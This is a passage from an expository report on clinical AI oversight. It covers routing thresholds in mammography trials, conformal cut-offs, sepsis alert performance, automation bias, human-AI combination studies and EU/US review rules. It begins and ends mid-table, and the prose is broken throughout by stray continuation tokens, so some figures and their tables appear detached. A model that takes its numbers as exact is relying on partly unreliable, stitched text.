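| One | 11,000 | About 2 |
| None | 2,000 | 6 |

The benefit of a second reader depends on how independent the two readers' errors are, as with a reactor's voting channels. If each reader misses 30% of 6 cancers, both will miss about 0.5 on average (6 × 0.3²) if their errors are independent, and 1.8 if they always overlook the same tumours.

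Each step down the table saves 9,000 readings. Removing the first reader loses at most 1.3 cancers, but removing the last loses 4.2. The last reader therefore examines about 2,140 images for each cancer that would otherwise be missed. If a missed cancer is equivalent to 2,000 readings, as assumed above, keeping this reader is not quite worthwhile. If it were equivalent to 3,000, the programme should keep the reader.

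An automated score can also trigger an extra human reading. In the UK study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), two people read every mammogram without seeing the software's result. If they decided against a recall but the software had flagged the mammogram for recall, a panel of senior readers reviewed it. This protects against human misses but doesn't reduce the readers' workload.

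### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers tested the middle row of the table in a randomised trial called MASAI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women assigned to either AI-supported reading or the standard two readers. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations that the Transpara software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which readers were to display only after their own first look. Examinations that the software failed to process went to two readers as usual.

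In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The table combines the two papers with interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

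| Result | AI-supported reading | Two readers for all |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Readings fell by 44% and detection rose by 29%, with almost no change in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but did not establish a decrease.

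The extra detection more likely came from the marks and the visible scores than from the routing, since removing a reader cannot by itself reveal more tumours. The researchers showed readers the scores partly to influence how they read. A programme that copied only the routing might therefore get the savings without detecting the extra cancers. Some of those cancers may never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths. It used one AI product and one make of scanner.

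The radiologists kept the final decision on whom to recall. The software flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk. Under the protocol, the radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9%. Automatic recall would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 whom the radiologists recalled.

Reducing the number of readings saves less time than it sounds, and a threshold that does so can increase radiologists' total work if the recall rate rises. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of radiologists' working time at Norway's breast centres. Replacing one of two readers with software would save about 3.3 person-years nationally, but if the recall rate then rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments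 would take about 4.6 person-years.

### Leaving low-risk images unread

A Spanish trial tested the strategy in the bottom row of the table. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026) reports that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues studied 31,301 women, comparing standard double reading with a strategy in which nobody read the images that Transpara classed as low risk. Two radiologists with AI support read the rest. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, lists the cut-off as a score of 7.

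The strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. For every 10,000 women, that is 10 more cancers found and about 60 more healthy women recalled. Both rates rose with ordinary mammography but stayed about the same with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast.

Overall detection can rise even if the software misses cancers in the unread images, because better reading of the riskier third can find enough extra tumours to outweigh those missed in the rest. To learn how many cancers the software missed, researchers would have to follow the women with unread images until their next screening.

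Archives of images that people have already read offer a partial answer. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, in which sending only the riskier images to people could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In the invented programme, the low band holds 10% of all the cancers.

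Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, asked how many cancers that radiologists now catch would be missed if a model decided which mammograms they read. They applied the open-source model Mirai to 114,229 mammograms from one US centre, where a single radiologist's decision counted for each examination. With a threshold of 0.20, three-quarters of the mammograms would have gone unread, including 223 with cancer. Radiologists had missed 82 of those cancers, so the rule would have missed 141 that they caught. It would also have prevented 5,803 recalls of healthy women, 63% of all false recalls.

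At a threshold of 0.05, the rule would have removed 36% of the images and lost 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. Bernstein and colleagues estimate no net loss at this threshold, but they assume that radiologists with fewer images to read would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the remaining images. They call the 30% figure hypothetical.

The 0.20 threshold also illustrates how a statistical formula can conceal a judgement about costs. It maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity (the share of ill patients flagged) plus specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) minus 1. If *π* is the share of patients with the disease, this minimises expected cost only when

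*M*/*F* = (1 − *π*)/*π*

At this centre *π* was 0.76%, so the ratio is about 131. A false alarm here means that a radiologist reads a healthy image, which Hovda and colleagues estimate takes about a minute. Using this threshold therefore treats a missed cancer as equivalent to roughly two hours of a radiologist's time. Few patients would accept that, and Bernstein and colleagues do not recommend the threshold.

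### Abstention and conformal methods

A system that abstains decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a person. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes a mammography system from the company Vara that refers an examination to a radiologist when it cannot rule out suspicious findings with enough confidence. Its developers tested it on 1,193,197 past examinations.

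Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough. Conformal methods, a family of statistical techniques, set the cut-off from past cases and guarantee a limit on the error rate, even if the scores are not calibrated. For cancer screening, one version works like this:

1. Collect the scores of 199 past cancers that played no part in training the scorer.
2. Sort them and find the tenth lowest.
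3. Leave new images unread only if they score below that value.

If the next cancer comes from the same population as the 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the tenth lowest past score only if it takes one of the bottom ten places, a probability of 10/200, or 5%. At that rate, about 3 cancers would go unread in a programme with 60. With *n* past cancers and the *k*th lowest score as the cut-off, the probability is *k*/(*n* + 1).

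Applying the same procedure to healthy images gives an upper cut-off, above which the system could recall patients without a human reader. It would abstain on images that score between the two cut-offs.

The guarantee holds even if the scores are random. The rule would still miss only 5% of cancers, but it would also remove only about 5% of healthy images from reading. A better scorer would remove more healthy images while missing the same share of cancers.

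The 5% miss rate is also an average across tumours, so the rule might miss 1% of large ones and 15% of small ones. It is averaged over possible sets of past cases too. For a cut-off based on one particular set of 199, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.4% to 8.4%. Developers must also calibrate on cancers separately. A guarantee of 99% accuracy over all patients would be worthless here, because calling every image healthy is right 99.4% of the time.

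The guarantee can fail if a change in the patients or equipment makes new cancers look different from the old ones. Suppose a new scanner lowers the scores of some tumours, so that 15% of cancers fall below the cut-off. The programme then misses 9 cancers instead of 3, with no warning from the software. A change in prevalence does less damage. If the number of cancers doubles but they look the same, the rule still misses 5% of them, which is now 6 cancers.

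### Thresholds that go out of date

Google's researchers set a mammography scorer's threshold using images from 2016, and it failed when they tested the scorer in London clinics in 2023 (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). They ran the system silently at 12 sites, so its output did not affect any patient. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

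The AUC was 0.98 in both periods, so the scorer still ranked women as well as before, but the scores had shifted relative to the threshold. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. There had been a sign of this shift in the older data, in which the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer.

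The shift in MASAI was smaller and in the other direction. The developers expected about 10% of examinations to score 10, but only 7.2% did, so fewer women than planned had two readers.

Software updates can also change scores. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of one product gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. This improvement roughly halved the share of those cancers in the lower bands, so evidence about a band from the older version no longer describes the same group of patients.

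A clinic can track the share of patients in each band from the first day, as Kelly and colleagues did with recall rates. Counting missed cancers is much harder. In the invented programme, the low band holds 6 cancers a year on average, but chance alone could make the count anything from 2 to 11. If the true average doubled to 12, the count would exceed 11 only about half the time. Having a radiologist check a random 5% of the band would not help much, because those 450 images would contain 0.3 cancers on average. A better check is to look up all the women in a cancer registry, which takes years.

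Local testing before use is essential because a scorer's performance may differ from one setting to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports an average AUC of about 0.89 for mammography scorers, but estimates that it could be between 0.73 and 0.96 in a new setting.

### Diabetic-eye screening without a reader

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, has gone further than mammography in letting software decide alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial of an autonomous system in 900 people with diabetes. The system detected retinopathy in 87.2% of those who had it and cleared 90.7% of those who did not, with no specialist checking its results at the time.

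The FDA authorised the system, IDx-DR, in 2018 only for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It gives one of three results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, screen again in 12 months, or retake the images because they are not good enough. It does not choose a treatment or check for other eye diseases.

These restrictions limit the harm from the system's errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The system refers 87 of them, along with 84 healthy people, so about half of its referrals are correct. A specialist examines everyone it refers, so a false alarm leads to one unnecessary appointment. Of the 829 patients it clears, 13 have the disease. They should be tested again within a year, and retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for that to be in time for most of them.

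The narrow intended use also keeps the patients similar to those in the trial, and a fixed threshold depends on that similarity. However, the clinic has to enforce this restriction. If staff use the system on someone with sudden vision loss, a negative result could delay urgent care for a condition the system was not designed to detect.

### Sepsis scores in hospitals

Sepsis scores are used much more widely but work less well. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of the first version that found an AUC of just 0.63.

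Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites, they found, for each site, the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

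| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Patients without sepsis who were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 17% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 12% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 6% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 4% |

A hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold for sepsis alerts. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would catch more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but it would also raise more false alarms. Each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, so a score of 30 may not mean the same risk at both. The model also did better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, which is easier to predict than sepsis that begins during a long stay.

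These figures count each patient once, but staff receive alerts from a stream of scores, 96 per patient per day. If each score had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 62% of healthy patients would set off at least one alarm every day. Successive scores for the same patient are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but repeated scoring still adds false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counts once and 0.62 when each score counts separately. Only about 4% of alerts were correct.

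Alerts at that rate are worthwhile only if the benefit of one true alert outweighs the harm of 24 false ones. The threshold rule also treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed, but each extra alarm makes staff less likely to respond to the next. If staff ignore half of all alerts, a threshold that flags 60% of cases leads to a response in only 30%. Lowering the threshold to catch more cases could then make things worse.

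Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate. Another remedy is to have a high score trigger a less urgent action. For alerts meant to predict sepsis within 12 hours, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. If a high score instead put the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, that number would drop to between 4 and 8. Nurses could check the patients on the list before calling a doctor.

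Epic advises against relying on the model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four systems met the criteria for sepsis in that period. Abstaining in this way is sensible only if staff know about it, because anyone reassured by the absence of an alert will be wrong about some of the sickest new arrivals.

Once a score is in use, it can distort the evidence about its own accuracy. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four systems, so the effect was probably small. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have been a better test, but the hospitals already depended on them.

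## Human approval before a decision takes effect

A hospital can require a clinician to approve a software's score before anyone acts on it. The clinician is then a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms. This protects patients only if the clinician catches the software's errors, and the clinician can also do harm by overruling the software when it is right.

### What a second look is worth

Suppose an AI misses 5% of patients who have cancer, and a human reader working without it misses 10%. If either can flag a patient, the cancer goes undetected only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, they both miss 5% × 10% = 0.5% of these patients. But tumours that an AI misses are often hard for people to see too, and a reader who knows that the AI found nothing may look less carefully. If the reader misses 60% of the patients the AI missed, 5% × 60% = 3% go undetected, six times as many as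 with independent errors.

Even then, the reader catches two in five of the patients the AI missed. But nobody could have predicted that share from the reader's overall miss rate of 10%. To find out how much a sign-off helps, a hospital has to measure how readers do on the cases the AI gets wrong.

Under many approval rules, the AI proposes a treatment, which goes ahead only if a clinician agrees. If the AI misses 5% of ill patients, the clinician misses 10%, and their errors are independent, then 5% + 10% − 0.5% = 14.5% of ill patients go untreated, nearly three times as many as with the AI alone. The clinician can stop unnecessary treatment of healthy patients, but if a hospital requires signatures only on positive results, nobody checks for ill patients the AI missed.

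In a third arrangement, the reader sees the AI's result on every case and makes the decision. Let *a* be the AI's miss rate, *c* the share of its misses that the reader also misses, and *d* the share of its correct detections that the reader wrongly overrules. The share of ill patients who go undetected is

*ac* + (1 − *a*)*d*

A reader's sign-off reduces missed diagnoses only if *d* < *a*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the AI's miss rate, *c* is the share of its misses that the reader accepts, and *d* is the share of its correct detections that the reader overrules. With *a* at 5% and *c* at 60%, the reader must overrule fewer than 2.1% of correct detections. If the reader overrules 3%, total misses rise to 5.9%, and the hospital would do better without the reader. If the AI missed only 1% of patients, the limit would be 0.4%. The better the AI becomes, the fewer mistaken overrides a reader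 can make before the sign-off does more harm than good. A reader who accepts everything has a *c* of 100% and a *d* of zero, so the miss rate stays the same and the patient waits longer.

### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Sánchez considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No AI had produced the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice. A hospital would be unlikely to accept a real product with the 30%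 error rate of the last 40 suggestions.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from June to August 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on using AI critically. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come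 from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

Studies of pathologists have found lower rates, though the rates depend on what the researchers count. In a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 12 readings a pathologist adopted its error and became less accurate. Those 12 are 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong, which is the rate that measures the pathologist as a check, and 0.2% of all readings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Since the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, the rate on wrong advice must have been higher. In another 29 assessments, experts corrected a mistake after receiving good advice.

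The setting probably explains some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Of the nine that found it, five used online workers with no stake in the outcome, and the three that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker bias. Figures from online workers may therefore exaggerate the danger of automation bias in a clinic. But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise can't be the whole explanation.

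Some experts make the opposite mistake. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, but AI assistance did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. Their *d* in the formula above was too high, so telling them to be more sceptical of AI would have made them less accurate.

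### An experiment on the effort of disagreeing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a much larger experiment in its discussion of automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Some workers could reject a figure with one click, while others also had to enter the correct one.

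Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In a model that controlled for differences between workers, the two groups were equally accurate.

That exchange can harm patients in medicine, where a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. A form that demands a written reason for disagreeing with the AI, but none for agreeing, makes it more work for clinicians to correct a miss. A hospital could ask for a reason in both cases, or only for agreeing with a negative result.

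A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required applying the definitions of the different types of emissions. Workers who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier also did worse. These results suggest that a reviewer needs to know the subject well enough to find the error, and that asking for more care does not replace that knowledge.

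### Whether the pair beats the machine

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals for human sign-off, some more demanding than others: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Synergy has proved hard to achieve.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are fairly direct evidence about human approval.

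People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments show this pattern.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

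Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one also cannot tell whether the machine's answer is right, so many of their overrides are mistakes.

Better AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

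These averages do not show that hospitals should drop the sign-off whenever the AI is more accurate. Most of them count all errors equally, so a reader who catches one cancer but causes three needless appointments lowers accuracy and may still do good. They also measure ordinary performance, while the reader may be there for rare failures, such as a scanner fault that makes the AI's output nonsense. But anyone who defends a sign-off for these reasons should be able to say which errors the reader is supposed to catch.

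Dividing the work between a person and an AI may produce better results than having the person repeat the AI's work. Only 3 of the 106 earlier experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task, which is too few to support a conclusion. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that divided the work did better against both standards. That finding is exploratory, since tasks that are easy to divide may also differ in other ways, but it favours routing rules like those in breast screening over requiring a person to approve every case.

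### What the person is able to change

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify designs by how much a person's answer can affect the result. From the theory of computation they borrow the oracle machine, a program that can pause and ask an outside source a question. Here the source is a person. A question is "real" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, leaving aside the option to stop the process. They distinguish three set-ups by the number of real questions and illustrate them with a route planner.

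| Set-up | Real questions | Route planner | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, but the person can stop the process | The driver accepts or rejects one route | The person tires, trusts the machine too much or lacks the courage to stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the output | The driver chooses among several routes | A confusing display or a hurried judgement, with no later check |
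| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | The driver and planner settle destination, timing and stops together | Fatigue, unclear roles, or many answers that barely affect the result |

Chiodo and colleagues classify a doctor who can only approve or reject a treatment plan as doing "trivial monitoring", their technical term for oversight in which a person can do nothing except stop the process. Baum and Laux classify the same doctor as a gate. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to stop a process can be crucial for safety. If a drug could kill the patient, the doctor's power to reject it may be the only one that matters.

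Failures of human oversight can be grouped under five headings: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person and outside pressures. One example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver could brake or take the wheel, but had been given nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified them for 4.1 seconds, and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left. A more attentive driver might have saved the pedestrian, but the design relied on constant attention from someone with no task. A clinician who approves hundreds of correct results in a row is in a similar position, though usually with more time to respond.

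Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. Each real question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. Answering questions can also make a choice manageable. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, routes, far too many for anyone to pick from a list. However, investigators find it harder to work out which answer led to a bad result. Chiodo and colleagues think this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it is unavoidable.

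Their case for involved interaction is theoretical, and the nearest clinical test only partly supports it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that analysed a case, compared its reasoning with the clinician's, criticised both and invited discussion. Seventy US doctors used it on written cases and did better than doctors with conventional resources, but no better than the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

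### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A possible remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. Everett and colleagues tested this by randomising doctors to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who judged first scored 75% initially and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis, while those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, because the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

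The AI was usually right, so doctors who followed it more closely scored higher. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer should help when the AI is wrong, and Everett and colleagues didn't add errors to the AI's answers to create more such cases, so this result doesn't refute the remedy. Among the doctors who judged first, seeing the AI's answer improved the diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

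When doctors in the trial pasted their first judgement into the AI along with the case, the AI's answers shifted towards it, despite instructions to ignore it. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor may mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. The software should therefore analyse the case before it receives the doctor's opinion, and the doctor should record an opinion before seeing the software's.

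Combining diagnoses from a doctor and an AI can work well when neither sees the other's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes simulations with more than 2,100 written cases, in which groups that mixed doctors and AI models made the most accurate diagnoses. The advantage was greatest for open-ended questions. To get the same benefit, a clinic would have to pay for a full human diagnosis of every case, which would remove most of the savings of a quick sign-off.

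### Warnings and withheld advice

Another approach is to tell reviewers which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

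The result is promising, but planted errors may be easier for other models to spot than real ones. The studies of AI panels found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If all three raters share ChatGPT's error, the light turns green on a wrong answer, and the doctor may check it less carefully than with no light. A trial using the model's own errors would show whether the light works on them too.

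Software can also withhold advice when its prediction is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduces the harm from automation bias but increases false negatives, possibly because clinicians take silence as reassurance, as with the sepsis alerts that are unreliable in the first hour. Displaying "no assessment made" would at least prevent that confusion.

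### Seeded cases, second reviewers and workload caps

A hospital can measure its reviewers as these trials did, by planting cases with known errors among the real ones and removing the planted cases before anyone acts on them. This estimates *c* directly, but small samples give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. If reviewers catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to 30% to 50%. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. A hospital that plants only swapped digits would conclude that its reviewers catch four errors in five, when they may catch fewer than one in three of the errors that require expert knowledge.

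Seeding errors is less certain to make reviewers more alert. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the workers saw three wrong figures at the start, and they were no better at catching later errors than those who saw three correct ones. Beck and colleagues did not vary whether workers learned of their mistakes, and regular feedback might do more.

A second reviewer helps in the same way as the first and has the same weakness. In the opening example, 3% of ill patients went undetected after one reader. If a second reader misses 60% of those patients, 1.8% of ill patients remain undetected. If both readers see the same reassuring score and the second misses 90%, 2.7% remain undetected, and the hospital has doubled its reading costs to detect another 0.3%. One second reader who sees neither the score nor the first reader's opinion is more useful than two who see both.

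Caps on workload have a plausible rationale but little evidence behind them. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial took between 10 and 12 minutes per case, so someone who signs off 60 such cases an hour cannot be doing comparable work. Yet in *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts gave in to wrong advice (about 7%), although it left their estimates further from the truth. Among Beck and colleagues' workers, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy before statistical adjustment and a positive one after it. A cap can give reviewers time to check cases carefully, but a hospital would still need seeded cases to find out whether they do.

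### What US and EU rules count as review

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, the FDA expects developers to explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it has performed. The FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time for such a review when a decision is time-critical, so software for those decisions is not exempt. Software that analyses medical images, such as a program that scores mammograms, is not exempt either, however well clinicians can review its recommendations.

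The time-critical rule accounts for the fact that a signature given in seconds is a poor safeguard. But the test as a whole concerns what the software makes possible, so it is still met when a doctor could read the explanation but never does. The evidence that explanations improve decisions is also mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024. In 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations, though this was another exploratory result.

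Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Act's strictest approval requirement covers most uses of remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

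Chiodo and colleagues argue that the word "effectively" rules out trivial monitoring alone, and that regulators should specify which set-ups satisfy the law. The Act sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Its requirement that they remain aware of automation bias is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, since doctors with 20 hours of training still followed planted errors.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that came into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Stand-alone systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these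 products, so most diagnostic software in European hospitals does not have to comply until then.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who approves each decision. That official can end up with the blame. Without the official's approval to point to, the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

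Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence.

One reply is that the first step is too sweeping. People do catch some of the AI's errors, and on tasks where they are the better judges, a person and an AI together outperform either alone. A reader who catches 40% of the cancers an AI misses is useful, even if it would be misleading to promise that readers will catch them all. Green's critique concerns government decisions such as bail and benefits, where the right answer is often disputed and officials rarely find out that they were wrong. A pathologist, by contrast, can often check a result against further tests.

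Gaube and colleagues share the worry about an illusion of control but offer a different reply. They accept that people cannot provide oversight in some settings. Elsewhere, they would assign the job explicitly, train and equip the people who do it, and judge the arrangement by whether it reduces harm. They also treat oversight as one layer among several, so that no one has to rely on it to justify a bad system. This answers Green only if hospitals and agencies measure the results, and a rule that requires a signature gives them little reason to do so.

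Both sides would therefore want evidence about particular reviewers working with a particular system, so they disagree less than they appear to. Suppose a hospital decides that no more than 2% of ill patients may go undetected, and its AI misses 5%. Its reviewers would have to catch at least 60% of the AI's misses and never overrule a correct detection. If tests with seeded cases show that they catch only 40%, the hospital needs a better AI or a different way of using its reviewers. Until then, it should not count a reviewer's signature as meeting its standard.

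## Human supervision with the power to intervene

A hospital or airline can let a machine act without approval for each decision and have a person supervise it, intervening only when something goes wrong. This saves labour, but it protects people only if the supervisor can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before it is too late.

### The time budget

Let *R* be the time a supervisor takes to notice a problem, decide and act. Let *H* be the time from the start of the problem to the last moment when acting would still prevent harm. *H* is shorter than the time to the harm itself. If a tank will overflow in 20 seconds and its valve takes 4 seconds to close, someone has to press the button within 16. Both times vary from one occasion to the next, so the veto works with probability

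*P*(*R* < *H*)

Suppose *H* is always 12 seconds and a designer has tested two alarm displays. With display A, most people respond quickly, but a few take a long time to work out what is wrong. With display B, everyone takes about the same time.

| Response time | Display A | Display B |
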